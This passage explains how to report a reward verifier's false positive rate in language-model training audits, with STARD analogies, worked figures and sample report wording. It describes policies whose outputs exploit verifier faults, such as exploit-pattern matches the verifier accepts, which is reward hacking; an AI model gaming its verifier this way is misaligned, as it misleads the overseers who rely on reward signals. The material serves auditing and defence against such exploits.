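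A longer checklist may not help much, because researchers often leave out items that existing ones require. Bossuyt and colleagues report that the 2003 version of STARD raised the average number of reported items by only 1.4. In *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* examined 114 radiology articles and found that fewer than a fifth gave the cross tabulation, the item a reader most needs to recalculate a rate. A team that generates the two blocks automatically from its audit records is less likely to omit an item.

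### Signs of a faulty report

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| An error rate with no population | Look for the prompts, the checkpoint and the sampling method. If any is missing, the rate describes only the labelled cases. |
| An "FPR" whose denominator is accepted outputs | Find the denominator. In the specimen, the estimated 2,070 wrong acceptances are 5.0% of wrong rollouts, 3.5% of accepted rollouts and 2.1% of all rollouts. Only the 5.0% is an FPR. |
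| A "hard set" score quoted as the verifier's accuracy | Find out how cases entered the set. The specimen's verifier is right on 53.5% of the 400 borderline and exploit-match labels, but on an estimated 96.1% of all rollouts. |
| Zero failures with no upper limit | Find the number of independent gold-wrong outputs, n, and calculate 3/n. |
| A trend over releases whose case mix changed | Compare the counts by stratum, then recalculate every release on one fixed mix. |

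Careful researchers make these mistakes too. The "false-accept rate" that Zouak and colleagues published is an example of the second, and anyone who quotes OpenAI's 59.4% as the faulty share of SWE-bench Verified makes a mistake like the third. Gupta and Joshi's survey makes the fourth when it reports that a rule-based checker produced "no false positives" on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, without giving a denominator or an upper limit. If the checker graded one response per problem and 100 of them were wrong, its FPR could be as high as 3%. If a strong model wrote the responses and only 30 were wrong, the FPR could be as high as 10%.

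A change in the mix of cases can make the overall FPR rise even when the verifier improves. Suppose the audit of one release contains 300 ordinary wrong outputs, of which the verifier accepts 1%, and 60 exploit matches, of which it accepts 80%. Its FPR is 51/360, or 14.2%. Developers then repair the verifier so that it accepts only 60% of exploit matches and still accepts 1% of ordinary wrong outputs. The next audit contains 200 ordinary wrong outputs and 160 exploit matches, so the published FPR nearly doubles to 98/360, or 27.2%. Applying the new acceptance rates to the old mix gives 39/360, or 10.8%, which shows the improvement.

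This recalculation requires counts by stratum from both releases. Without them, the auditor has to run both versions on the same cases, which should not be chosen from the old version's errors.

Test sets change for good reasons. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on a standard set on which its recent models scored almost perfectly, and would report results on a harder one instead. Scoring methods can change too. The GPT-5.5 card adjusts scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, for answer length, and recalculates the older models' scores to match. GPT-5 scores 63.1 without the adjustment and 57.7 with it, while GPT-5.5 scores 56.5 with it. Comparing GPT-5.5's adjusted score with GPT-5's unadjusted one would show a fall of 6.6 points, but the fall is 1.2 points when both scores are adjusted.

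### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A developer with two results can quote whichever suits its purpose, such as the 5.0% to support starting a run or the 144 out of 180 to request money for repairs. Medical researchers face the same temptation even with a single result. Bossuyt and colleagues added study hypotheses to STARD because a study without a specific hypothesis may invite "spin" in its conclusions.

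A single pooled figure would not remove the temptation, because whoever chooses the mix can largely determine it. The better protection is to write down, before labelling starts, which result governs which decision and what value would change that decision. Zhang did this in the leaky test-suite experiment by setting the 1.5-point margin in advance. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) sets similar requirements for software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Makers must describe pre-specified test methods and datasets, and must test enough cases from important subgroups to give each its own estimate and interval.

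In the specimen, the rule and its outcome would take one more entry:

> Before labelling, the team decided to continue training only if the upper end of the FPR interval was below 10% and the verifier accepted rollouts containing each known exploit pattern at most 10 percentage points more often than other rollouts for the same prompts. The FPR meets the first condition (7.4%). The second condition fails because the verifier accepts 81% of rollouts containing "approximately" and 62% of the others for the same prompts. Training pauses until the team repairs this fault.

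Sometimes an outsider needs one number from an audit, for example to compare several verifiers. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026) suggests that a reviewer choosing between a study's estimates should first identify those relevant to the question, then use the study's stated primary endpoint and pre-specified test set to decide between those that remain. For a question about ordinary training rewards, the first step rules out the enriched figures.

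A fixed rule binds the decision but cannot stop someone from quoting half of the report later. The auditor can make this less likely by supplying a sentence that is short enough to copy and contains both results:

> At step 400, the verifier accepted an estimated 5.0% of wrong rollouts (2.6% to 7.4%). A targeted search confirmed seven faults, six of which occur in the policy's own outputs.

The rule will not cover every fault found in an audit. If the engineer's edits had exposed a trick that worked on most prompts, the team would be right to pause even with both conditions met. It should record the pause as a departure from the rule and give the reason, much as researchers following STARD separate pre-specified analyses from exploratory ones.
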